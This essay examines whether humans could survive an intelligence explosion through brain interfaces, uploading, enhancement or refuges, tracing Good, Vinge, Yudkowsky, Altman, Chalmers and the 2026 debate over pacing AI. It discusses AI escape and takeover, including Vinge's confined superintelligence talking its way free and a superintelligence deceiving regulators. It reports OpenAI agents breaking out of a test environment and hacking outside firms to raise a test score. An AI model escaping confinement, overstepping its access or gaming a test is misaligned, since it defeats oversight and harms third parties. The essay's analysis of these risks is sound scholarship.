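# Can humans escape an uncontrollable intelligence explosion by merging with machines?

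## The intelligence explosion, transhumanists and singularitarians

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical feedback loop in which machines design ever better machines and quickly far surpass human intelligence. It would produce superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Some transhumanists, who hold that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, think people could survive such an event by changing themselves. They might connect their brains to the machines, move their minds onto computers, or raise their own intelligence until they could keep up. Critics answer that if the process is beyond human control, people could not escape it this way, or could not do so in time. Many of these critics are singularitarians, who expect an intelligence explosion and think it will decide the future. The two camps grew out of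 the same circles and share members and vocabulary.

### Good's argument

The computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, added a mechanism and gave the idea its standard form.

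*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

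Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often leave out the condition. The condition is also odd, because Good assumed that the designers would have to ask the machine how to control it.

A machine that could design a better machine would set off an intelligence explosion only if two conditions held. Somebody would have to put it to work on the design, or it would have to start unprompted. Each improvement would also have to make the next one easy enough that the gains did not dwindle. Good addressed the first condition by considering a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job. He replied that such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit, by acquiring new equipment. He offered little more than a guess on the second condition, that if engineers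 could build a machine with ordinary human intelligence, doubling the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. He gave no rate of growth, and the later debate over takeoff speed is largely about what that rate would be.

Good thought it more probable than not that the machine would arrive before the end of the twentieth century, and he opened the paper by declaring that human survival depended on building it early. Another writer had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but remarked that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative, since the human race might become redundant.

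Good made two passing remarks that bear directly on escape by self-change. In the founding 1965 paper, he expected that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual work would perhaps come from people and machines in very close partnership, which others were already calling "symbiotic". This places human–machine combination before the explosion. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) allowed that machine intelligence might reach a ceiling, in which case the main hope of explosive progress would lie with "specially bred men and women". He thought there was probably no ceiling, and added that if there was one, it might last only until the bred geniuses worked on the problem. He thus saw smarter people as another way to start an explosion, and did not suggest that they would be a defence against one.

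Good's comments on defence were about the machines' purposes. In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Late in life he still expected an intelligence explosion, but he no longer trusted that the machines would be docile. Barrat found a biographical note that Good had written in the third person to accompany an award in 1998. In it, Good suspected that the word "survival" in his famous opening sentence should now read "extinction". He thought international competition would stop anyone from preventing a takeover by the machines.

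### Vinge and the runaway

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, brought the word "singularity" to the subject. In a short piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he compared the creation of greater-than-human minds to the centre of a black hole and wrote that the world would then "pass far beyond our understanding". Ten years later he set out the full case at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended". He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

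Vinge listed four ways the Singularity might happen. Single computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that the users counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. The last two involve enhancing humans, so Vinge's Singularity is a broader category than Good's explosion of machines designing machines. Later writers have mostly conflated the two. Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* that the intelligence explosion is now often called the singularity.

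He expected the speed of change to cause a loss of control. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, but humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at far higher speeds would outpace humans roughly as humans outpace animals, and they would create still more capable minds at ever shorter intervals. From the human point of view, this would be "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control".

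Could people prevent it? Vinge took three proposals in turn and rejected each.

- A ban would fail because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the work only ensures that someone else gets there first.
- Confinement would fail because of the difference in speed. A prisoner whose jailers thought a million times more slowly would, over some years of his own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free.
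- Built-in rules of conduct would fail because rules strict enough to work would make the machine weaker than its unrestricted rivals, and human competition would favour the rivals.

The first and third of these are claims about incentives, and they depend on the assumption that competitors cannot make and enforce an agreement. Vinge asserted this with little argument. He was more careful about whether the Singularity was possible, claiming only that it would happen if it could. He conceded that there might be no Singularity if the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right about the limits of machine minds, or if the brain's computing power turned out to be far greater than most estimates.

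Although Vinge said that nobody could stop the Singularity, he also said that "we are the initiators". Just as small things set off avalanches, people's choices about starting conditions might make the result less hostile, though he admitted that the right choices might be hard to identify. He proposed Intelligence Amplification, which meant using computers to build up human intelligence so that people themselves would cross the threshold. He expected this to be much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans. Most of his suggested projects were modest, such as letting human–computer teams into chess tournaments, or designing decision software that takes guidance from its user as well as giving it, but some involved connecting computers directly to the nervous system. He thought that a direct link into the brain carrying even 100 bits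 per second would help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million, if surgeons could place an enormous web of electrodes with great precision. For more bandwidth than the brain's existing pathways offer, he suggested putting the electrode grid in place while an embryo's brain was still forming, and proposed trying it on animals.

Amplification in Vinge's sense is a way to reach the Singularity, not to avoid it. He had hoped it would be the safer way, but by the end of the essay he no longer claimed that it was. One of his informal reviewers had warned that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge also thought that, because humans evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, a mind built from scratch might well turn out kinder than one with a core "based on fang and talon". He claimed only that the proposals deserved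 consideration and might give people more options. His best hope was that humans "would become their own successors", and many transhumanists have since hoped for something similar.

### The transhumanist vocabulary

The philosopher Max More led the Extropy Institute, an early transhumanist organisation. His lexicon of the movement's terms defines transhumanism as a family of philosophies of life that seek to use science and technology to carry intelligent life beyond its present human form and limits, "guided by life-promoting values" (More, 2001).

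A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Uploading, also called whole-brain emulation, means running a person's mind on a computer by copying the working structure of the brain. More's entry lists its purposes as easier upgrading, self-modification and a backup in case of accident. Enhancement means raising human intelligence by biological or technical means, from drugs to the selective breeding that Good mentioned. Merging means joining a human mind and an AI so closely that they act as one system.

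Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend, which is what Good asked for in 1959. A hard takeoff is an intelligence explosion too fast for people to respond to, and a soft takeoff is one slow enough for them to adapt.

More's lexicon also has an entry for "singularity", which shows how the two camps differ. More credits the term to Vinge, but describes a time when "our self-guided evolutionary development accelerates enormously", with AI as one source of power among several, alongside neuroscience, nanotechnology and perhaps uploading. Humanity itself accelerates in More's entry and stays in control, whereas the process in Vinge's essay escapes human control. More's picture makes it natural to speak of going along with the Singularity, but a reader who starts from Vinge's will want to know who "our" and "self" refer to.

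### Believers, activists and Kurzweil

"Singularitarian" has had at least three meanings. Mark Plus, a contributor to the same Extropian circle as More, coined it in 1991 to mean simply a person who believes in the concept of a Singularity.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher then at the start of his career, turned "singularitarian" into a word for activists. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) quotes an earlier definition, on which a singularitarian advocates the idea that technological progress will bring about a singularity. Yudkowsky replaced it with one that required a singularitarian to think the creation of greater-than-human intelligence desirable and to work towards it. He called "act" "the key word". The change suited a group that was already impatient with talk. The announcement of the mailing list *LIST: Singularitarians* describes the Extropians' list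 as its original parent and gives as one reason for the split that the parent had too little discussion of "what to do now".

The *Principles* are much more optimistic than the views people now associate with Yudkowsky. He thought humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible. He opposed suppressing dangerous technologies, comparing it to steering a car "by shooting out the tires". He also held the transhumanist hope of endless growth in mind and intelligence for every human being. His definition of a singularitarian excludes anyone who expects the first uploaded person to win everything and wants to be that person, leaving everyone else "out in the cold".

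Yudkowsky later lost this confidence. In the 2001 revision of the text, he recalls having once been sure that a superintelligent mind would be super-ethical, but says that matters had since become more complicated. He lists as a real possibility that superintelligences would have no particular reason to be fond of humanity. He went on to ask how to design a benevolent mind in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The Singularity Institute, which he had co-founded in 2000 and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, eventually described its aim in wholly defensive terms. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues state that aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The activism continued, but its goal had changed from hastening an intelligence explosion to making it survivable.

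The inventor Ray Kurzweil then broadened the word's meaning again. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* has a chapter called "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", and he applies the name to anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought about what it means for their own life, whether or not they act on it. Kurzweil is also the best-known advocate of merging with machines, so the most famous self-described singularitarian is on the transhumanist side of the argument over escape. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* records that some people later used the word for "merging with technology" itself, and that Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps in jest, that the original activists rename themselves the "Elder Singularitarians".

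The labels have never sorted people into opposing groups. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, Worley tells newcomers to read the transhumanists' FAQ first. By 2014, when Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* argued that "transhumanism" was the better word for the general public, few people were willing to call themselves singularitarians.

### The critique and its two branches

From here on, "singularitarian" has the broad sense of anyone who expects an intelligence explosion and sees it as the event that will decide the future, whether they welcome or dread it. A transhumanist can also be a singularitarian, as Kurzweil is. An "escape route" is any proposed way for people to survive an explosion by changing or moving themselves rather than changing the machines. "The critique" is the claim that the explosion will outpace anything people do to themselves, which both transhumanists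 and singularitarians can hold.

People who accept the critique disagree about what humans can still do. The activist branch holds that people still decide how the process begins, because they can design the first machine well or refuse to build it. An activist may want enhancement for its own sake, as Yudkowsky did in 2000, and object only to relying on it to keep pace with machines. The fatalist branch, whose best-known writer is the British philosopher Nick Land, holds that nobody directs the process, so neither careful design of the first machine nor a brain implant can steer it. Vinge, who wrote before the branches separated, combined the two views. He argued that competition makes the Singularity inevitable, but that people may still choose how it begins.

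## Whether an uncontrollable process can be escaped

One objection applies to every escape route at once: that the idea contradicts itself. If humans cannot control an intelligence explosion, they cannot control the part of it that is supposed to save them. Set out in steps, the objection runs:

1. Humans cannot control the intelligence explosion.
2. Implants, uploads and enhancement are products of that same process.
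3. To escape by means of them, people must choose when they arrive and what form they take.
4. So people cannot escape by means of them.

The conclusion follows from these premises only if we also assume that nobody can control any product of a process that nobody controls, which is false as a general rule. No one controls the economy of a large country, but a customer can still choose which shoes to buy. Logicians call this mistake the fallacy of division, which is assuming that what is true of a whole is true of each of its parts. A critic can repair the argument only by defining "cannot control" strongly enough to cover the parts too.

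The premise that implants and uploads come out of the same process is also questionable, because it depends on how the critic defines that process. In Good's explosion, machines design machines, so a brain implant that surgeons and engineers develop is not a product of it, even if the implant uses the same chips. Vinge counted brain interfaces and improved biology among the ways the Singularity might happen, so by his definition an implant is part of the process.

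Chalmers describes a further possibility, in which machines surpass humans first and enhance people afterwards, because their designers gave them values that favour it. The implant would then be entirely a product of the explosion, but people would not have to choose its timing or form. This works only if the machines already have suitable values, in which case the main danger has passed.

### Four senses of "uncontrollable"

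People who call a process uncontrollable may mean that nobody can stop it, that nobody can steer it, that nobody can undo it, or that nobody can predict it. How strong the objection is depends on which of these they mean.

If the claim is only that nobody can stop the explosion, the objection that humans cannot escape it fails. People cannot stop a hurricane, but they can escape one by driving inland. However, they have cars and roads that do not come from the storm, forecasters give them several days' warning, and the storm eventually ends. An intelligence explosion might offer none of these advantages.

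Boarding a moving train is a closer comparison, because the means of escape is the thing the person cannot control. Someone on the platform cannot stop the train or choose its route, but can still decide to get on. So an uncontrollable process can itself provide an escape route. But the train has to be moving slowly enough to board, and the passenger then goes wherever it goes. Boarding is therefore an escape if "escape" means not being left behind, but not if it means that humans go on deciding where they are headed. Transhumanists and their critics often disagree about enhancement because they mean different things by "escape".

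The claim that nobody can steer the explosion is the hardest to assess because it has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, no human choice affects any part of the process. The objection that people cannot escape by merging is then valid but circular, because a critic could know that no human choice has any effect only by already knowing that nobody can choose an implant. On the weak version, people cannot set the overall direction of the process but can still make choices within it, so the objection is invalid.

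Only fatalist critics can use the strong version. Activists already accept that human choices can affect the process, at least at the start, so they need another objection to enhancement, such as that it will come too late or do too little.

An arms race shows how people can make free choices and still produce a result that none of them chose. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the AI labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI companies can each race or slow down. A company gets *T* if it races alone, *R* if both slow down, *P* if both race, and *S* if it slows down alone. When *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, since *T* beats *R* and *P* beats *S*. Both therefore race and get *P*, although each would have got *R* if both had slowed down.

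Neither company can end this race alone, but the two could end it together if they could enforce an agreement. A penalty for racing larger than both *T* − *R* and *P* − *S* would make slowing down the better choice for each. To impose the penalty, someone would have to be able to detect racing.

The payoffs also depend on what the companies believe. If each thought that winning the race would destroy the winner too, *T* would fall below *R*, and each would slow down if it trusted the other to do the same. Governments may reason as companies do. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States might try to prevent advanced AI, the consensus was that it would not, because prevention would make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

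The participants in a process may be able to control it together even if none of them can control it alone. Without an agreement, each can still decide much about its own products. A company racing to sell brain implants would choose the electrodes, the surgery and the release date. Its customers would have less choice than they seem to, because anyone who declined an implant might fall behind those who accepted.

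If the claim is that nobody can undo the explosion, the objection fails again, but people would have to act before they lost control. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of one, the extinction doctrine, expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, and hold that nobody could regain it once the machines were pursuing goals incompatible with human interests. Irreversibility also counts against some escape routes, since a person who regretted a destructive upload, in which the scan destroys the brain, could not go back.

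Unpredictability does not make escape impossible either, since people can flee a danger they do not understand, but it does make a good escape route hard to choose. People can insure against a fire without knowing when it will come because they know what fires do. But if the world after an explosion would be beyond human understanding, as Vinge thought, nobody can say which implants or other changes to a person would be useful in it.

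### Altman's merge

Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its chief executive, argued briefly in *The Merge* (2017) for going along with a process that he did not think anyone could stop. He reported that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merging of humans and machines between 2025 and 2075, but he thought it had already begun. He wrote that phones control what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel, and search engines determine what they think. People in turn improve these systems, and he called this process "co-evolution".

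Altman writes that this "probably cannot be stopped", because science eventually achieves whatever the laws of physics allow. "Eventually" sets no date, so the claim is compatible with a delay of decades. It also leaves open what form the merge will take, and Altman relies on this when he describes two possible outcomes. Humans might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence", a bootloader being the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do. Or they might work out what a successful merge looks like. He ends by asking for worldwide coordination, which would make no sense if he believed that nobody could steer the process. The essay is consistent if he means only that the process cannot be stopped, and not that it cannot be steered.

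The coordination is less certain to work. A ban on superhuman AI fails if a single holdout builds one, and Altman's plan fails if a holdout builds one that has merged with nobody. So a world that could secure a successful merge could probably also slow AI down. Altman might answer that fewer people would need to be forced to merge than to obey a ban, because they would gain an advantage by merging instead of giving one up. That reply is reasonable only if a person merged with a machine outperforms a machine alone.

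He calls a merge the best case because he expects two species that both want to be dominant to come into conflict, so he thinks everyone should want a single team. But he uses "merge" for anything from electrodes in the brain to everyone becoming "really close friends with a chatbot", and a friendship would do little to help a person keep up with a superintelligence. If the merge has already begun, as he claims, his own evidence suggests that the human half is losing influence, since he describes finding the algorithms very hard to resist and becoming addicted to the internet until he made an effort to fight it.

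In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, and that he later told a podcast, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development". He has not given up on merging, and has co-founded a brain–computer interface company, Merge Labs. Someone can consistently believe that a technology will arrive eventually and want it to arrive later. Still, the pause shows that a leading company can pause training for a while when it is alarmed enough.

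### Withdrawal

People might also try the simplest form of escape, which is to retreat to a bunker or a remote island. The charge of incoherence does not apply here, because such refuges are not products of AI research, but the plan has practical difficulties.

Chalmers lists four possible places for humans in a world with machines far more intelligent than they are:

- **Extinction** needs no explanation.
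- **Isolation** means that people go on living with little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side or both have moved into virtual worlds.
- **Inferiority** means that people share a world with the machines as their inferiors.
- **Integration** means that people become superintelligent themselves, by enhancing their brains or by uploading and then enhancing the result.

Chalmers prefers integration. He suspects that inferiority would be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster than people, and that it would make human lives feel less significant. It might be more bearable if the machines valued human happiness above all else. But he thinks that people who integrate will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely if they want to match the machines in the long run.

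He rejects isolation because he expects many people to find it unattractive, comparing it to a society that shuts its eyes to progress elsewhere. He does not ask whether isolation would work. Elsewhere in the paper he concludes, as Vinge does, that nobody could confine a superintelligence that wanted to leave. If so, people probably could not keep one out either, and isolation would then last only as long as the machines tolerated it.

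The machines could also endanger humans without being hostile. Chalmers points out that humans and machines may compete for space and energy, and that people could not expect to survive in the long run if a powerful system valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence. Even a community that hid well and bothered nobody could be at risk, because it would still take up space and use energy.

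Refuges work best against disasters that end. People in a well-stocked shelter might outlast a pandemic or the worst years after a nuclear war, then come out to rebuild. A superintelligence would not go away, so a shelter could help only if the explosion failed partway, for example if early machines caused a catastrophe and then broke down because nobody was left to maintain them. That possibility may justify building a few refuges, but they would save very few people.

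Mars is the most ambitious refuge anyone has seriously proposed. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) describes how Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, visited Elon Musk's rocket factory after the two met in 2012. Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and he soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor the company.

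Accounts differ on the most famous part of the story, Hassabis's remark that AI would follow the colonists. Isaacson, who interviewed both men, does not include it. A *New York Times* history of OpenAI includes it in a conditional form. As Gizmodo quotes it, Hassabis replied that the idea was sound "so long as super-intelligent machines didn't follow" the colonists and wipe them out there. The investor Peter Thiel gave the bluntest version in an interview reported by UnHerd (2025), quoting Hassabis as saying "my AI will be able to follow you to Mars". Thiel was retelling the story more than a decade later, so the conditional version is safer to rely on.

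The objection is sound, whoever made it. Distance protects people from a storm because a storm covers a limited area and does not follow them. Distance only delays something that expands or pursues. If a ship leaves a year ahead of a pursuer that travels twice as fast, the pursuer catches it after travelling for a year. A machine might not need to travel at all, because a Mars colony would depend on computers for its air and water, and radio signals from Earth reach Mars in about 3 to 22 minutes.

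Musk kept the plan. He told Isaacson in 2023 that getting to Mars was "now far more pressing" because of AI, and in the same conversation said he was starting an AI company to make AI safe. He had already founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, partly because he thought AI would be safer if it were tied closely to individual people and acted as an extension of their will. He has thus backed leaving Earth, merging with machines and making AI safer at the same time, as one would expect of someone who did not fully trust any of them.

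### Is the process beyond control?

This report has so far assumed that the intelligence explosion would be uncontrollable. In 2026, many of the people building the most advanced AI said publicly that such an explosion might happen and that they wanted to prevent it.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. It sees "a real risk" that capabilities would then accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It adds that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools for a coordinated slowdown. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but does not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories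 include Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

They describe an arms race in which no company can control the pace alone, though perhaps all of them could together if they had some way to check on one another. Because they work inside the race, their account of the pressure is good evidence that it exists. It is much weaker evidence that the tools for checking can be built, since nobody has built them. In a September letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026), a group of state lawmakers nevertheless called coordinated pacing "likely the only" means of preventing a catastrophe and urged the companies to agree on a framework immediately.

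Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks that the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of those who build it and the societies that govern it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the view that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. He wants development to go more slowly, and proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. In terms of the four senses, he holds that people can steer and slow the process but cannot stop it.

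Amodei's own company, Anthropic, had sounded more willing to stop. In June, it called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause AI development temporarily or at least slow it down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). The two positions may be closer than they look, because a temporary pause that every country joined would not give anyone the lead. But Amodei presents his argument as one against any pause, even though it applies only to pausing alone.

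Anthropic's conduct gives some idea of how much a single company can do to slow AI development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build the next one, and that it put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. So a company in the lead can slow down voluntarily, but Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long as the one his company chose. Researchers can also keep using older models during the wait. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

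A law could bind the whole American industry, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Some of the resistance is to Amodei himself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He argues that new technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable, and that regulation can change what is profitable. But he objects to leaving that job to Amodei, the head of the company that is winning the race. Unlike Vinge, who describes a runaway process, Karpf thinks the process can be controlled but is in the wrong hands.

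*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives a different reason for doubting that the explosion is uncontrollable. It charts views of AI by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. It calls the view that superintelligence will overcome all the obstacles "technological determinism". Many heads of AI companies hold this view, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology because they think nothing else can protect people.

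Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster but clinical trials still take years. If they are right, people will have many opportunities to influence how society changes, even if they cannot control the research itself.

Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI is close to doing the research alone. Most tests of self-improvement use tasks whose results are easy to check, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. This is compatible with METR's finding, since a tool can speed up researchers without being able to replace them. The result may not hold for next year's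 models, so the researchers plan to repeat the test. Amodei accepts that models cannot yet build their successors without people, but expects they could soon.

The argument from obstacles is weakest in assuming that people will stay in charge of the obstacles. Regulators can delay a drug because companies obey them. A superintelligence that could deceive or overpower regulators would not have to wait for a clinical trial. Kapoor and colleagues have good grounds for expecting a slow transformation as long as machines work within human institutions, but weaker grounds for expecting machines far more capable than people to stay within them.

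Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion leaves room for control. He claims only that superintelligence will arrive "absent defeaters", meaning anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Defeaters could include a war, a disaster or a decision not to go ahead. He thinks the last kind, which concerns motivation, is the most likely, though he does not think it obvious that there will be any. He also describes a "cautious intelligence explosion", in which designers make each generation of machines strongly averse to creating the next, so that people can study it before deciding whether to continue. He calls this "very far from foolproof". Amodei's waiting period has the same purpose but relies on people, rather than machines, for restraint.

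The evidence from 2026 supports a limited version of the claim that the process is uncontrollable. No single company or country controls the pace of AI, and nobody has shown that they can control it jointly. But people still make the decisions, and some of their decisions have slowed particular companies. The process may not yet be uncontrollable in the strong sense, but it would become so if machines could carry on the research without people and no longer did what people told them.

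### The four conditions

The objection that escape is incoherent therefore fails logically. People can escape something they cannot stop, and can even use one of its products to do it. Whether they could escape an intelligence explosion by changing themselves depends on four conditions, any of which might not hold.

1. **It comes in time.** The technology must exist, work and reach people before the point at which their choices cease to matter. An implant that becomes safe ten years after that point is no use, unless the machines choose to provide it.
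2. **The human part contributes.** A person joined to a machine must add something that the machine could not do as well alone. Otherwise rivals who leave the human out will win, unless some enforceable rule holds them back.
3. **The person survives.** Whoever comes out of the procedure must be the person who went in. A successor with the same memories might be a fine thing to leave behind, but leaving it behind would not be an escape.
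4. **Human aims still govern the result.** The combined system must go on pursuing what people care about. Someone could live through the explosion as a passenger and find that the destination was a terrible one.

All four conditions must hold, so moderate confidence in each leaves little confidence that all of them will. If, for illustration, each condition had a 70 percent chance of holding given that the ones before it held, the chance of all four would be 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. Efforts to meet one condition can also make another harder to meet. Rushing to have an implant ready in time leaves less time to find out what it does to the person. Handing more of the thinking to the machine makes the combined system more competitive but leaves less for the human part to contribute.

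## Whether human enhancement could arrive before superintelligent machines

The first of the four conditions is that enhancement arrives before superintelligent machines. Transhumanists were already arguing about which would come first in 2001, on a panel at EXTRO-5, a conference of More's Extropy Institute. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who later co-wrote a technical roadmap for whole-brain emulation, expected a soft takeoff led by people who had augmented themselves. Peter Voss, an AI developer, replied that computers able to enhance people greatly could enhance themselves even more.

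Voss's reply assumes that machines are easier to improve than brains, which is probably true. Engineers can copy a program, test a thousand altered versions overnight and delete the failures, but surgeons can't experiment on people's brains that way. However, the reply applies only to enhancement that needs very capable computers. More modest improvements could still come earlier, though they might not be enough for humans to escape an intelligence explosion.

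### Reasons to expect machines first

Ten years later, Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, spoke at a British transhumanist event about a film on Kurzweil that repeatedly expresses the hope that humans and machines will merge. David Wood, a futurist and transhumanist, recounted the talk in *Future Technology* (2011). In his account, Tallinn said that spreadsheets and search engines have made people more effective for decades, and that people expect this to continue. Tallinn then compared a new kind of AI to an intercity train approaching at several hundred kilometres per hour, and hoping to merge with it to standing on the track and trying to hitch a lift. Wood concluded that a merger requires a soft takeoff.

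Tallinn gave three arguments that the takeoff might be hard:

- **It needs no endless curve.** Critics say that Kurzweil's forecasts rely on exponential trends that cannot continue. Tallinn answered that only one point matters, the one at which computers become better than people at writing software.
- **The right algorithm can come as a surprise.** In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem centuries old, and almost nobody had expected it. Someone might solve AI in the same way.
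- **The hardware is already waiting.** Every year without the right algorithm, computers get faster. The first true AI might therefore start on a machine far more powerful than it needs, with the internet's other computers to take over. Tallinn called this a "hardware overhang".

The first argument has since had something close to a test. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged in May, and that many staff rated its code about as good as human work. No hard takeoff has followed so far. Writing software is only one part of AI research, and someone still has to decide what is worth building. Wiles is also a doubtful example of sudden progress, because he had worked on the proof in private for about seven years before his surprise announcement, and his first version had a gap that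 took more than a year to close.

The overhang looks smaller than it did in 2011. AI companies now train models on as many chips as they can get, and Anthropic says shortages of computing power or energy could stall progress. But a much more efficient algorithm could bring the overhang back, because enormous data centres would already be available to run it.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2008) reached the same order of events by asking what else people would have invented by the time they could enhance themselves. He considers an extreme case in which researchers scan people into computers neuron by neuron, then make the uploads smarter in careful steps. The researchers would need computers considerably more powerful than a brain, because the simulation must reproduce every accident of biology that affects thought. They would have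 had years of detailed pictures of neural circuits to study. To upgrade a mind without driving it mad, they would also need to understand how the brain's parts produce intelligence. Somebody with only some of this computing power and knowledge could already build an AI.

He compares the task to enlarging a living bird to the size of a Boeing 747. Building the aeroplane from scratch is hard but easier than that, and anyone who understood flight well enough to enlarge the bird would no longer need it.

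AI developers have since built capable systems while learning very little about the brain, which gives them an even greater advantage than Yudkowsky supposed. He also thought the most likely way to scan a brain was molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom), but microscopists have mapped whole insect brains without it. That makes scanning easier than he expected, but a scan alone does not produce a working emulation of the brain.

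He was more tentative about milder enhancement. He argued that raising an average person to an IQ of 140 is different from raising a Nobel laureate beyond the human range, and that if the result is no smarter than the smartest people alive, the same effort might be better spent finding one of them. He also feared that regulators would refuse to allow the experiments. But he did not claim to be highly confident that safe AI would be easier than enhancement, and said he might change jobs if someone found a good enough enhancement technique.

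He argued more firmly against stopping work on safe AI in the hope that enhanced people would later do it better, because that plan fails catastrophically if enhancement comes late. Someone who thinks enhancement has a fair chance of arriving first can agree, since people can work on both enhancement and safe AI without knowing which will come first.

### How fast the machines might pull away

The economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of an intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky in 2008, and their exchange was published as a book in 2013. Hanson accepts that machines could speed up growth enormously. He rejects the idea of a "local" explosion, in which one AI system and a small team start with resources that are "tiny on a global scale" and quickly outgrow everyone else (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). He thinks intelligence is a large collection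 of separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it. A small project would have to get better at thousands of things faster than the rest of the world combined, while its rivals bought and built on one another's inventions.

Hanson bases his positive case on economic history. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he estimates that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers. Farming cut the doubling time to about 900 years, and industry brought the doubling time of the world economy down to about 15. Each new era grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the one before. If the next change follows the pattern, he says, the economy will double every week to every month, but dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months.

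Hanson's alternative is slower than a machine taking over the world in a week, but it is still very fast. If output doubled every month, the economy would be 4,096 times as large at the end of a one-year medical trial as at its start. Growth that everyone shares is less likely to put one machine in charge, but it would not leave regulators enough time to approve a brain implant.

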